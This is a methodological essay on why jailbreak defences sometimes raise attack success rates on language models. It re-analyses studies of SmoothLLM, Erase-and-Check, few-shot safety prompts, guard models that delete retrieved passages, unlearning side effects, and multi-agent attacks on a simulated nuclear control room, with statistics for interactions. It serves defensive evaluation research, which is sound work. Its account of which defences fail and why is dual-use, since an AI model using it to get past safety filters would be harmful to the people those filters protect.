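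Pratap and colleagues also report that in 283 records every shortened version of the prompt was unsafe, and that 91 of these records were successful jailbreaks. The published method would have blocked all 283. The software may have recorded the filter's warnings without acting on them. Counting those 91 records as blocked would lower the average ASR from 13.2% to 8.1%. Alternatively, "unsafe" may describe the model's answers to the shortened prompts. In that case, the defence would have changed what the model read, and DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0 to 11% could be a real effect of this implementation, though not of Erase-and-Check as published.

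This argument, which Pratap and colleagues don't make, rests on their written description and totals, so their code could show that it is wrong. If the description is right, the perplexity filter's two increases came from fresh answers or a difference in the pipeline. The same is true of the three increases under Erase-and-Check, unless the model was answering shortened prompts. However, fresh answers alone are unlikely to explain DeepSeek-R1's 11-point increase.

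The other six increases came under defences that do alter the prompt, so they could be real side effects. But they were measured with the same models and judge, and probably much of the same software. If that set-up can produce an 11-point rise without a real effect, Phi-4's 14-point rise under SmoothLLM is weaker evidence of a side effect than its p-value suggests. The quickest check would be to read DeepSeek-R1's harmful answers under Erase-and-Check in the public records, along with the exact prompts that produced them.

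## How a defence can make a model comply more often

The three defences in the audit that alter the prompt also vote over several copies, so either step could have caused a real increase in compliance. Other defences add instructions or examples, delete part of what the model reads, or change its weights, and any of these could also raise compliance.

### Noisy or reworded prompts

Pratap and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM's character noise disturbs the wording that refusals depend on. If so, a strongly aligned model would still refuse the noisy prompt, while a model that was already close to complying would comply. More noise should then widen the gap between the defended and undefended arms on borderline models. They state this as a testable prediction, but ran SmoothLLM at only one noise level.

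They proposed this explanation after seeing a result they call unexpected, so it wasn't one of the predictions they fixed beforehand. It also fits Phi-4 better than Granite. Granite complied with 56 of the 100 undefended prompts and should have been at least as easy to push into complying, but its ASR fell by seven points under SmoothLLM. And Phi-4's ASR rose under all three altering defences, including Semantic Smoothing, which rewrites the prompt fluently and adds no character noise. A cause that all three share, such as the vote or an unusually low undefended score, would explain more of the pattern.

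Pratap and colleagues propose a related mechanism for Semantic Smoothing. A paraphrase may happen to word the request in a way that safety training didn't cover. Attackers aim for this when they rewrite a harmful request to sound persuasive.

The best evidence that rewording can raise compliance comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested two other defences of this kind. Self-Paraphrase has the model reword the question before answering it, and Retokenization splits words into unusual tokens. The table shows the percentage of about 200 unsafe XSTest questions that each model accepted.

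| Model | No defence | Self-Paraphrase | Retokenization | SmoothLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1 | 24.1 | 33.2 | 16.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1 | 21.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 31.5 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 31.2 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5 | 30.2 | 18.6 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

Llama's rise from 7.5% to 31.5% under Self-Paraphrase is too large to be chance. An unpaired test gives p ≈ 10⁻⁹, which easily remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 65 cells in the full table. DeepSeek's rise under Retokenization (p ≈ 0.0006) is only just significant after the same correction. None of the rises occurred under SmoothLLM, the one defence here that adds random characters.

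Zhang and colleagues explain the Self-Paraphrase results by saying that a paraphrase often preserves the harmful intent. That would explain why the defence doesn't help, but not why acceptance quadruples on Llama. For acceptance to rise, a paraphrase that keeps the harmful intent must also lose something that made the model refuse. Alternatively, the paraphrase may lose the harm itself. The judge in this study labelled answers as compliance or refusal, so if the model reworded a dangerous question into a harmless one and answered that, the answer would still count as accepting an unsafe question. Reading the paraphrases would show which happened.

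Heavier noise probably lowers the ASR, because the model stops understanding the request. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) separates safe answers from comprehension failures, which most evaluations count together. Of 343 prompts that drew harmful answers in their original form, 242, 299 and 235 led to comprehension failures under three kinds of alteration, while only 67, 34 and 65 led to safe responses. These counts don't cover regressions, where a refusal becomes a harmful answer, but they suggest that ASR won't keep rising as noise increases, even if a little noise weakens refusals.

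*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports that ASR fell significantly as the share of disrupted text rose, the opposite of what Pratap and colleagues predict. This doesn't test their prediction directly, because the defence repairs the prompt after disrupting it, and the experiments used program-generated attacks, whereas the audit used role-play prompts collected from people. But one of the two attacks, PAIR, produces fluent text, so the result still counts somewhat against the noise hypothesis.

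### Majority voting

A vote can raise the ASR even if altering the prompt has no effect on the model. Pratap and colleagues don't work this out, and the derivation here is not theirs. Suppose a model complies with a certain prompt with probability p each time, and the defence collects seven independent answers and follows the majority. The result is harmful if at least four of the seven answers are:

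```
chance of a harmful majority = sum over k = 4 to 7 of  C(7,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(7−k)

p = 0.6:   0.290 + 0.261 + 0.131 + 0.028 = 0.71
p = 0.3:   0.097 + 0.025 + 0.004 + 0.000 = 0.13
```

C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the seven answers are harmful. The vote raises a 60% chance of compliance to 71% and lowers a 30% chance to 13%. In general, whatever the model already does more than half the time on a prompt becomes more likely.

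SmoothLLM uses ten copies, so a five-five tie is possible. The formula for its success rate counts a tie as a successful defence, which moves the break-even point from 50% to about 58%.

| Chance that one answer complies | Harmful majority of 7 | Harmful majority of 10, ties counted as safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 13% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 60% | 71% | 63% |
| 70% | 87% | 85% |
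| 90% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The vote's effect on the whole test depends on how compliance is spread over the prompts. With an ASR of 24% on 100 prompts, a vote over seven would change nothing if 24 prompts always work and the other 76 never do. It would cut the ASR to 6% if every prompt works 24% of the time. The largest increase, from 24% to 30%, comes when about 34 prompts work 71% of the time and the rest never work.

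That is also the limit for a vote over ten, so voting alone can't explain Phi-4's 38% under SmoothLLM if its true undefended ASR was 24%. The true ASR would have to be at least 31%, and 31% would be enough only if the compliance were spread in the most favourable way. Phi-4's 32% under Semantic Smoothing is close enough to the limit that voting plus some sampling noise could account for it. Granite's rise from 56% to 62.5% under the same defence is well within the limit, since a vote over seven could raise 56% to as much as 70%.

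Under Self-Denoised Smoothing, Granite's rate fell from 56% to 28%. A vote over seven samples could not have lowered it below 45%, so most of the fall must have another cause, such as masking and refilling the prompt.

Some evidence suggests that voting did not cause the Semantic Smoothing increases. Pratap and colleagues report that its votes were bimodal, with the copies of a prompt mostly all safe or all jailbroken. If nearly every vote is close to unanimous, few prompts have a compliance rate near the middle, so voting would have little effect on how often the model complies. The rewriting would then be the more likely cause of any real increase.

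The formula assumes that the answers are independent and that every copy has the same chance of success. Rewriting a prompt in seven different ways breaks the second assumption, because some versions may work much better than others. The outcome of the vote then depends on whether most versions work. If three rewrites always succeed and four always fail, the vote is always safe even though the average copy succeeds 43% of the time.

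To isolate the effect of voting, the experimenter can send the original prompt seven or ten times, unperturbed, and take the majority verdict. If the attack success rate rises as much as it does with the full defence, voting is enough to explain the increase. The model has to run at a temperature above zero, because greedy decoding would mostly return the same verdict every time.

Comparing the average compliance of single perturbed copies in the defended arm with the undefended ASR gives the effect of the perturbation, and comparing that average with the result of the vote gives the effect of voting. Neither comparison requires generating new answers if the software stored a verdict for every copy.

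### Added instructions and examples

Instructions that tell a model to be safe usually work, but adding text to them can undo some of the benefit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of safety instruction in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. A role prompt tells the model that it is a safe, harmless assistant. A task prompt tells it that its task is to give safe responses and that it must refuse harmful requests. They tested each prompt alone, with three ordinary questions and answers (such as one about the capital of France), and with three examples of refusing a harmful request.

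Each cell in their main table gives a safety score for 3,120 prompts, made by putting each of the 520 AdvBench requests into six jailbreak templates. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, judged the answers. Bold marks the cells where the examples had the opposite of the effect their theory predicts.

| Model | No defence | Role | Role + ordinary | Role + refusals | Task | Task + ordinary | Task + refusals |
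| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pangu 7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | **96.9** | 93.1 | **97.8** | 82.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5 | 95.5 | **95.1** | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | **92.8** |
| Qwen 7B | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3 8B with reasoning | 52.0 | 90.8 | **85.8** | **77.6** | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

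Wang and colleagues summarise this as an opposite effect on the two prompts. Examples raised the safety score of a role prompt by up to 4.5 points and lowered that of a task prompt by up to 21.2. (The largest gain in the table is actually 4.7 points, for a task prompt on Qwen3 8B, where the theory predicts a loss.)

Their theory has a separate mechanism for each prompt. For the role prompt, they treat the model as if it were working out what kind of assistant it is meant to be, and updating by Bayes' rule. Examples of good behaviour are evidence for "safe assistant", so they strengthen the role. For the task prompt, they argue that the examples compete for attention, the process by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. The weights add up to one, so extra text leaves less for the instruction:

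```
instruction's share of attention  ≈  length of instruction / (length of instruction + length of examples)
```

This theory assumes the difference between the two prompts rather than deriving it, because both mechanisms should apply to both. The formula depends only on length, and the role prompt is slightly shorter (22 words against 26), so it should lose slightly more attention. Examples of refusals should also be evidence for the task of refusing harmful requests. Wang and colleagues add that a role prompt benefits from coming first, but by their definition the task prompt also comes first.

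Six of the 20 cells with examples go against the theory. If either direction were equally likely and the cells were independent, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time. The cells aren't independent, though, because each pair shares a baseline. Two of the six contrary changes are tiny (−0.4 and +0.1 points). The other four range from 1.9 to 13.2 points, which is more than sampling noise would usually produce with 3,120 prompts.

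The support for the role-prompt half is weaker than the published averages suggest. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 2.0 points from ordinary examples, leaving out the reasoning model. The four remaining models in the table average 1.4, and including the reasoning model brings this down to 0.1. Across all four of their test sets, the average changes were:

| Examples added | Mean change in safety score | Standard deviation |
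| --- | --- | --- |
| Role + ordinary | −0.6 | 3.1 |
| Role + refusals | −0.9 | 5.4 |
| Task + ordinary | −3.0 | 7.6 |
| Task + refusals | −4.0 | 5.4 |

The standard deviations describe the spread over models and test sets, and the individual cells have no error bars. The missing error bars hardly matter for Qwen 7B's fall from 96.5% to 75.3%, because the standard error would be about two points even if the 3,120 prompts were only as informative as the 520 requests. It is less clear whether the fall would appear with other attacks. Each of the six templates accounts for at most 16.7 points, so two of them could have produced the whole 21.2-point drop.

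Most of these falls aren't regressions against the undefended model. Adding refusal examples to a task prompt on Pangu lowers the score by 3.4 points but still leaves it 8.3 points above the undefended model. Only two combinations in the table score below the undefended model. Both add ordinary examples to a task prompt, which left Qwen 7B 3.7 points worse and Llama 2 3.5 points worse. On HarmBench, with the same six templates, a task prompt with examples again left Llama 2 worse than no defence (85.6% against 89.7%), but Qwen 7B was better (80.7% against 76.8%).

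Wang and colleagues call their explanations hypotheses and say that examining the models' attention would help confirm them. Their theory predicts that the effects grow with the number of examples, but they always used three, so they did not test this. They argue that refusal examples harmed the task prompt more than ordinary examples did because the refusal examples were longer. But the one refusal example they print is shorter than the one ordinary example (22 words against 25), and ordinary examples did more harm on two of the five models.

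A defence that adds only an instruction, with no examples, can also make a model comply more often. PriorityGoal, which instructs the model to put safety above helpfulness, raised Llama 3.1 8B's acceptance of unsafe questions from 7.5% to 25.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests (p ≈ 10⁻⁶, unpaired). It also sharply lowered that model's mathematics score, so it may have disrupted the model generally rather than just its refusals. On DeepSeek, however, it had the best safety result of all 11 defences.

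### Removed context

A guard model that deletes part of the input can make an attack stronger by deleting text that counters it. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) proposes this mechanism for AI search tools, which find web pages and have a model write an answer from them. For each of 247 search queries, one of five web pages contained a false claim. The software split the pages into passages and gave the model the 12 most relevant. A guard model, Granite Guardian, first deleted any passage it judged harmful.

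An attack here succeeds when the answer repeats the false claim, which is different from complying with a harmful request. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each answer 1 if it stated the claim outright, 0.5 if it hedged the claim or gave it alongside the truth, and 0 if it avoided the claim. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of these scores.

When Llama 4 Scout wrote the answers, adding Granite Guardian raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 54.7% to 56.9%, with worse scores on 74 queries and better scores on 57. Zheng and colleagues call this "defense-as-amplifier" and explain that the guard removed truthful passages that contradicted the false claim.

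A split this uneven could easily be chance. If each of the 131 changed queries were equally likely to get better or worse, a split at least as uneven as 74 to 57 would occur about 16% of the time. The 95% intervals for the two ASRs mostly overlap (49.6% to 59.5% and 51.2% to 62.3%). On the other two models in the study, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the ASR fell slightly with the guard.

A bigger problem with the explanation is that the guard deleted very little. In the attacked condition, it blocked about 17 of roughly 2,780 passages (0.61%). Even if every deletion affected a different query, at least 114 of the 131 changed scores came from queries where the model saw the same passages as before.

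The distribution of scores suggests that something else differed in this arm.

| Guard used with Llama 4 Scout | False claim stated outright | Hedged or mixed | Avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89 | 92 | 66 |
| Granite Guardian | 120 | 41 | 86 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 85 | 98 | 64 |

With Granite Guardian, the number of mixed answers fell by more than half, and both extremes grew. Chance can't easily explain that shift. The 17 passages Granite Guardian deleted can't easily explain it either, because Llama Guard 3 deleted slightly more and left the distribution almost unchanged. The model answered at temperature zero, so ordinary sampling wasn't the cause, although greedy decoding still varies a little between runs. A difference in the settings or in the judging seems more likely. The middle category is also hard to label consistently. On a sample of 50 of Llama 4's answers, the judge's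 labels exactly matched one human reader's on 37 and the other's on 43, and every disagreement was by a single step.

The mechanism is still plausible, and Zheng and colleagues' data should be enough to test it. If deletions cause the harm, the extra successes should come mostly from the few queries that lost a truthful passage, and putting those passages back should remove the effect. Deleting the same number of passages at random would show whether it matters which ones the guard deletes.

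This kind of regression can occur only when the model reads several sources that disagree. It can't explain the perplexity filter's increases in the audit, because that filter doesn't delete part of a prompt and pass on the rest.

### Training that raises a different risk

A defence that changes a model's weights can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) measured this in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, using nine scores covering safety, fairness and privacy. They tested 32 defended models, each with a defence aimed at one of the three areas, and compared each model's scores in the other two areas with those of the original model.

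Out of 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant change, 83 of them for the worse. Those 83 include changes such as a safety defence making a model more likely to leak email addresses, and most are not safety regressions in the sense of a higher ASR. Meng and colleagues' closest measure to ASR is misuse, the share of plainly harmful instructions that the model doesn't refuse. In their own 12 combinations of a fairness or privacy defence with a model, misuse rose significantly in four, fell significantly in six and showed no clear change in two. These defences did not consistently weaken refusals, but a few had large effects. For example, training Llama 3.2 1B to forget private data with a method called NPO raised its misuse score from 37% to 50%.

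The tests compared five runs of each defended model with five runs of the original, using matched random seeds. A paired t-test on five differences gives p < 0.05 when their average is more than about 1.24 times their standard deviation. If results barely vary between runs, even a very small change can be significant, and one relative change of 1.9% was. About eight of the 166 tests would reach significance by chance, so chance can't account for most of the 128 significant results.

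The five runs don't cover variation in training, because the seeds changed how the models sampled their answers but not their weights. Training the same defence again could produce a model with different side effects, which matters if the claim is about NPO in general rather than one trained copy. The t-tests also don't account for the choice of test questions.

Meng and colleagues partly address the first problem by training four comparison models on school mathematics problems, with the same learning rate, number of steps and batch size as the defence. This shows how much any further training would change the score.

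| Model and defence | Risk score | Relative change with defence | Relative change with mathematics training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B, NPO | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Unbias | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Task Vector | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

Unbias and Task Vector are fairness defences, and a higher privacy-agreement score means the model's views on privacy are further from people's. In all four cases, the defence raised the risk more than the mathematics training did. But harmless training moved the scores up or down by 6 to 20%, so a side effect of that size may have nothing to do with the defence. Meng and colleagues chose these cases because the defence had increased the risk, which tends to exaggerate the gap.

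They then looked for a cause by searching the models in seven cases for neurons that affected both the risk the defence targeted and the risk that changed. Raising the activity of some of these neurons lowered one risk and increased the other. They found 83 such neurons in the NPO case. There, the model gave a probability of 0.238 to a word that signals compliance with a harmful instruction before the defence, and 0.309 afterwards. Resetting the 83 neurons to their original activity lowered the probability to 0.241, reversing 95% of the increase. Across the five cases where a risk had risen, resetting these neurons reversed between 22% and 95% of the increase. Resetting random neurons from the same layers, with similar activity, consistently had less effect.

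They then repeated the defence training with the weights attached to these neurons frozen. The NPO model's misuse score rose to 42% instead of 50%, and the defence still met its privacy target. In one of the other cases, the model trained with frozen weights ended up with a lower risk than before any defence. Freezing may have had its own benefits there, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. Training several models with and without freezing would help to separate these explanations.

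This is stronger evidence about a mechanism than the other studies here provide, because Meng and colleagues changed the suspected cause and the effect shrank. The evidence covers only a few selected cases, and they describe the mechanism as one possible pathway. This mechanism can't explain the audit's results, since none of the audit's defences changed the model's weights.

### What makes a mechanism credible

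A regression is easy to explain after seeing it. If Phi-4's ASR had fallen by 14 points under SmoothLLM, the obvious explanation would have been that noise breaks up the attack. A mechanism is more convincing if someone used it to predict a result that would otherwise be surprising.

The prediction also has to be one that would fail if the defence had no effect. Pratap and colleagues predicted in advance that the ASR with SmoothLLM would be at or above the undefended level. A defence that did nothing would meet that prediction, so meeting it can't support the claim that noise does harm. Their later prediction, that more noise widens the gap, is a better test because a defence that did nothing would fail it.

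The second kind of evidence is an effect that grows as more of the defence is applied. Voting allows unusually exact predictions of this effect. If a prompt succeeds 60% of the time, a vote should raise the rate to 65% with three copies, 71% with seven and 79% with 15. If a prompt succeeds 30% of the time, the rate should fall to 22%, 13% and 5%. An experimenter could estimate each prompt's success rate from repeated undefended answers, write down the expected ASR for each number of copies, and then run the votes on fresh answers.

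For character noise, the ASR would probably rise at first and then fall once the prompt becomes unintelligible to the model, so the prediction should include the noise level at which that happens. A rise with noise level could also be a measurement fault, because noisier prompts may produce more garbled answers, and some judges count garbled answers as harmful. Someone would have to read the extra successes at each level to check for this.

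The third is an ablation, which removes one part of the defence and keeps the rest. If the suspected part causes the regression, removing it should eliminate the regression.

| Suspected cause | Dose to vary | Ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character noise | Share of characters swapped, with one copy and no vote | Correct the swapped characters before the model reads the prompt |
| Majority vote | Number of copies | Score each copy separately, without a vote |
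| Added examples | Number of examples | Keep the instruction and remove the examples |
| Deleted passages | Number of truthful passages deleted | Put the deleted passages back |
| Changed weights | Amount of defence training | Reset the suspected neurons |

One new arm and one new calculation would help explain Phi-4's 14-point rise in ASR under SmoothLLM. The arm would take a vote over ten unaltered copies of each prompt, and its 1,000 answers would also give a much better estimate of the undefended ASR than the original single run. The calculation is the average compliance of the individual noisy copies before the vote. If that average is well above the undefended ASR, and the extra answers really are harmful, the noise is weakening Phi-4's refusals. If it is about the same, the noise isn't the cause, and voting could explain only part of the rise.

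## Testing whether the effect depends on the model, the attack or another defence

If random characters weaken Phi-4's refusals but not Granite's, the effect of SmoothLLM depends on the model. A significant result on one model and a non-significant result on another don't establish this interaction.

In the audit, SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's ASR by 14 points (p ≈ 0.03) and DeepSeek-R1's by 4 points (p = 0.125). The two rises differ by 10 points, but the standard error of that difference is 6.8 points (p ≈ 0.14), so the true effect could be the same on both models. The separate p-values are therefore not enough to conclude that SmoothLLM affects Phi-4 and not DeepSeek-R1.

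The quantity to test is the difference of differences:

```
interaction =   (ASR with defence − ASR without it, on model A)
              − (ASR with defence − ASR without it, on model B)

standard error = √( (standard error of the change on A)²
                  + (standard error of the change on B)² )
```

A and B can also be two attacks, or the presence and absence of a second defence. The few-shot study's claim that examples help a role prompt and hurt a task prompt is also a difference of differences. If all four arms use the same prompts, it is better to calculate the difference of differences for each prompt and average these values. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts.

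For SmoothLLM on Phi-4 and Granite, the interaction is 21 points with an unpaired standard error of 9.6 (p ≈ 0.03). But these two models are the most extreme of six, and the interaction isn't significant after correcting for the 15 possible pairs. The result is much clearer for Self-Denoised Smoothing, where Phi-4's ASR rose by 12 points and Granite's fell by 28. That interaction is 40 points with a standard error of 9.3 (p ≈ 0.00002), and it would still be significant after correcting for all 75 combinations of a defence and a pair of models. There are too few failed runs to explain it if they were spread fairly evenly over the models.

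Separate tests are enough when both effects are significant and point in opposite directions, because the difference between them is then always significant too. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports such a reversal in 150 simulations of ten language-model agents talking to each other. Giving safety instructions to more of the agents lowered an index of harmful group behaviour in English (p < 0.0001) and raised it in Japanese (p = 0.038). In a second study of 1,174 simulations in 16 languages, a direct test of the interaction with language gave p = 0.0003. The index combines several measures and isn't an ASR. The benefit in English appeared in all three model families tested, but the harm in Japanese depended on the model.

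Most reports that a defence's effect reverses don't test the reversal statistically. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested random text swaps, the kind of noise SmoothLLM uses, on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images and text. On one test set, the safety score fell from 6% to 1% on the smaller model and rose from 10% to 13% on the larger one. These changes differ by eight points, and an unpaired test would need about 160 harmful questions per arm for that difference to reach p < 0.05. On a second test set, the smaller model's score stayed at 14% and the larger one's rose from 30% to 32%, so the reversal didn't recur.

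### Why interactions need more data

Suppose an experiment tests two models, each with and without the defence, using equal numbers of prompts in all four arms. The average effect is half the sum of the changes in the two models, and the interaction is the difference between those changes, so the interaction has twice the standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, detecting an interaction takes four times as many prompts as detecting an average effect of the same size.

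Interactions are often smaller than the average effect, which makes them even harder to detect. If a defence lowers the ASR by 12.5 points on one model and 7.5 on another, the average effect is 10 points and the interaction, the difference between the two reductions, is 5. Detecting the interaction then takes 16 times as many prompts as detecting the average effect.

With 100 prompts per arm and success rates like Phi-4's and Granite's, an unpaired test has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of about 27 points. Having the same chance of detecting a 10-point interaction would take about 720 prompts per arm, compared with about 180 for a 10-point average effect. Pairing and repeated answers reduce these numbers, as they do for a simple comparison.

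Reversals are easier to detect because the interaction is the difference between two effects with opposite signs, so their sizes add. If a defence raises the ASR by 10 points on one model and lowers it by 10 on another, the interaction is 20 points and the average effect is zero.

### A warning prompt and a restricted tool

An experiment by Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, can show interactions between two defences and between a defence and a model. They gave each of four open models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool for fetching the page. They measured whether the model called the tool, which they call admission. One defence was a safety warning in the system prompt. The other was a sentence in the tool's description telling the model not to use it for harmful content. They ran every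 combination of the two defences once per request, at temperature 0.

The table gives admission rates in per cent. The last column is the warning's effect with the restricted description minus its effect without that description, with an approximate 95% margin of error calculated by assuming the arms are independent.

| Model | Neither | Warning | Restricted tool | Both | Interaction (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
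| Qwen-2.5-3B | 67.2 | 82.4 | 56.1 | 70.9 | −0.4 ± 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48.6 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 35.8 | −0.7 ± 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 69.6 | +1.1 ± 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.9 | 47.0 | 59.5 | 47.0 | +6.4 ± 11 |

On Qwen-2.5-3B, the warning raised admission by 15.2 points with the ordinary tool description and by 14.8 points with the restricted one. These effects differ by 0.4 points, with a margin of about 10, so the two defences show no detectable interaction. The warning's average effect, estimated from the same 1,184 runs, is 15 points, with a margin of about 5.

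None of the four interactions between the defences is close to significant. Their average is 1.6 points, plus or minus about 5, so an interaction of a few points remains possible. Nawal and colleagues don't report a test for an interaction. Calculating it request by request would probably reduce the margins of error, since all four arms used the same requests.

The warning's effect depends much more on the model. The warning lowered admission by 13.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B, a difference of 29 points, give or take about 9, from its effect on Qwen-2.5-3B. To avoid picking the most extreme pair, one can use a chi-squared test of whether the warning has the same effect on all four models, which gives p ≈ 10⁻¹¹.

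Model size alone doesn't explain the reversal, because the warning lowered admission by 18.9 points on Llama-3.2-3B, which is about as small as Qwen-2.5-3B. Model family alone doesn't either, because admission fell slightly on Qwen-2.5-14B.

Qwen-2.5-3B admitted 70.9% of the requests with both defences and 67.2% with neither, a rise of 3.7 points that could easily be chance. Testing only the combined defences would have hidden the large harmful effect of the warning and the large helpful effect of the restricted description.

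The software recorded the tool calls directly, so no judge could have caused the reversal. But it counted unreadable calls as no call. If the warning made Qwen-2.5-3B write fewer unreadable calls, admission would rise even if the model tried to fetch the same number of pages. Reading the outputs with no valid call would show whether this happened. The model can also refuse after reading a page, so a tool call isn't the same as a harmful answer. The published results don't show how often the model refused at that stage in these arms.

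### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Whether there is an interaction can depend on how one measures the change in ASR. Suppose 80% of attacks succeed against an undefended model, and two block-only filters each stop half of them, independently of each other. Either filter alone lowers the ASR to 40%, and both together lower it to 20%. The second filter therefore lowers the ASR by 40 points alone but by only 20 points when added to the first. This difference is a 20-point interaction, even though neither filter affects how the other works. The interaction disappears if one measures the change as a ratio, because each filter halves the ASR with or without the other.

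A third scale uses the odds, which are the ASR divided by one minus the ASR. Statisticians usually take the logarithm and compare log-odds. If a defence doubled the odds of a harmful answer on every model, it would have no interaction in log-odds but a large one in percentage points:

| Undefended ASR | Defended ASR | Change in points | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.0% | +1.0 | 1.98 |
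| 24% | 38.7% | +14.7 | 1.61 |
| 56% | 71.8% | +15.8 | 1.28 |

The middle row is close to Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. A defence that shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every model could therefore produce that rise on Phi-4 and almost no change on a model that nearly always refuses. Explaining the contrast between Phi-4 and the four resistant models doesn't require a special weakness in Phi-4.

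Doubled odds would have raised Granite's ASR from 56% to about 72%, but the ASR fell to 49%. An effect has the same direction on all three scales, so when a defence raises the ASR on one model and lowers it on another, there is an interaction whichever scale is used. The choice of scale matters when both effects go in the same direction and the undefended ASRs differ.

A logistic regression tests the interaction in log-odds:

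```
log-odds of a harmful answer =   a
                               + b × defended
                               + c × model B
                               + d × defended × model B
```

"Defended" and "model B" are 1 if they apply and 0 if not, and d is the interaction. The ordinary version fails if an arm has no harmful answers, because the log-odds of zero are infinite. It therefore can't be used for the four models in the audit with an undefended ASR of 0%.

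The best scale depends on the question. Percentage points show how many more harmful answers users would get per 100 attacks. Ratios suit filters that block independently. Log-odds suit models with very different undefended attack success rates, since they can't predict a rate below 0% or above 100%. Testers should choose a scale before seeing the results, because trying all three makes a false positive more likely.

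Nawal and colleagues report another interaction that is clear on more than one scale, in which translation affected harmful requests more than harmless ones. On four commercial models, translating requests from English into Igbo raised admission of harmful requests from 39.1% to 73.3%, while admission of harmless requests went from 95.5% to 95.3%. The gap between the two admission rates shrank by 34.5 points (95% interval 30.8 to 38.1, from a bootstrap over whole requests).

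The interaction remains when measured in log-odds. Percentage points alone could be misleading, because the admission rate for harmless requests had little room to rise. If translation had multiplied the odds of admission equally for harmful and harmless requests, the rate for harmless requests would have risen to about 99%, but it didn't rise at all.

### A guardrail stack that helps one model and not another

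*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal with a larger set of defences. In its test, a team of five AI agents, all using the same model, runs the simulated control room of a nuclear power plant. An attacker sends the team messages over up to ten turns. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, such as core cooling, so the simulator determines the result, not a judge.

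The researchers tested GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without a stack of ten guardrails, in a normal and an accident scenario, and with and without an agent acting as safety advisor. Each of the eight combinations had about 72 sessions per model. The table shows how the guardrails changed the attack success rate (ASR).

| Scenario | Safety advisor | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Interaction (points) |
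| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Yes | 18.1% to 1.4% (−16.7) | 33.3% to 43.1% (+9.8) | 26.5 |
| Normal | No | 26.4% to 20.8% (−5.6) | 38.2% to 33.3% (−4.9) | 0.7 |
| Accident | Yes | 40.3% to 29.2% (−11.1) | 33.3% to 33.3% (0) | 11.1 |
| Accident | No | 23.6% to 29.2% (+5.6) | 40.8% to 44.4% (+3.6) | −2.0 |
| Average | | −6.9 | +2.1 | 9.0 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that attack success fell by 16.7 and 11.1 points on GPT and rose by 9.8 points on Claude. (They say the 11.1-point fall occurred without the advisor, but their table shows it with the advisor.) Attacks on Claude succeeded in 24 of 72 sessions without the guardrails and 31 of 72 with them. An unpaired test of that difference gives p ≈ 0.23, so the result doesn't establish that the guardrails made Claude less safe.

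The interaction in the first row is stronger, at 26.5 points with a standard error of 9.3 (p ≈ 0.005), and would remain significant after correcting for the four rows. Most of it comes from the large improvement on GPT, so it is evidence that the guardrails helped GPT more than Claude. The p-value assumes that the 72 sessions are independent, but they came from 36 attack strategies tried twice each. If both tries of a strategy always had the same outcome, p would be about 0.045. Matching the strategies across arms could strengthen the evidence again.

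Averaged over all four rows, the guardrails had a significant effect on GPT (p ≈ 0.04) but not on Claude (p ≈ 0.6). The interaction test, which checks whether those two effects differ, gives p ≈ 0.09, so comparing only the first two p-values would overstate the evidence that the effect depends on the model.

With the guardrails on in the normal scenario, adding the advisor lowered GPT's ASR from 20.8% to 1.4% and raised Claude's from 33.3% to 43.1%. This comparison reuses the 1.4% and 43.1% from the first row of the table, so the apparent second reversal isn't independent support for the first. If GPT's single failure in 72 sessions was partly luck, both estimated interactions are too large. Lee and colleagues say that their sharpest result depends on this one combination and needs repeated runs.

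They also found in the logs that the Claude-based advisor approved many requests from impostors that the GPT-based advisor vetoed. This difference is a plausible cause, but it complicates the comparison because changing the team's model also changed the advisor. Testing a Claude team with a GPT-based advisor would show whether the interaction comes from the operators or the defence.

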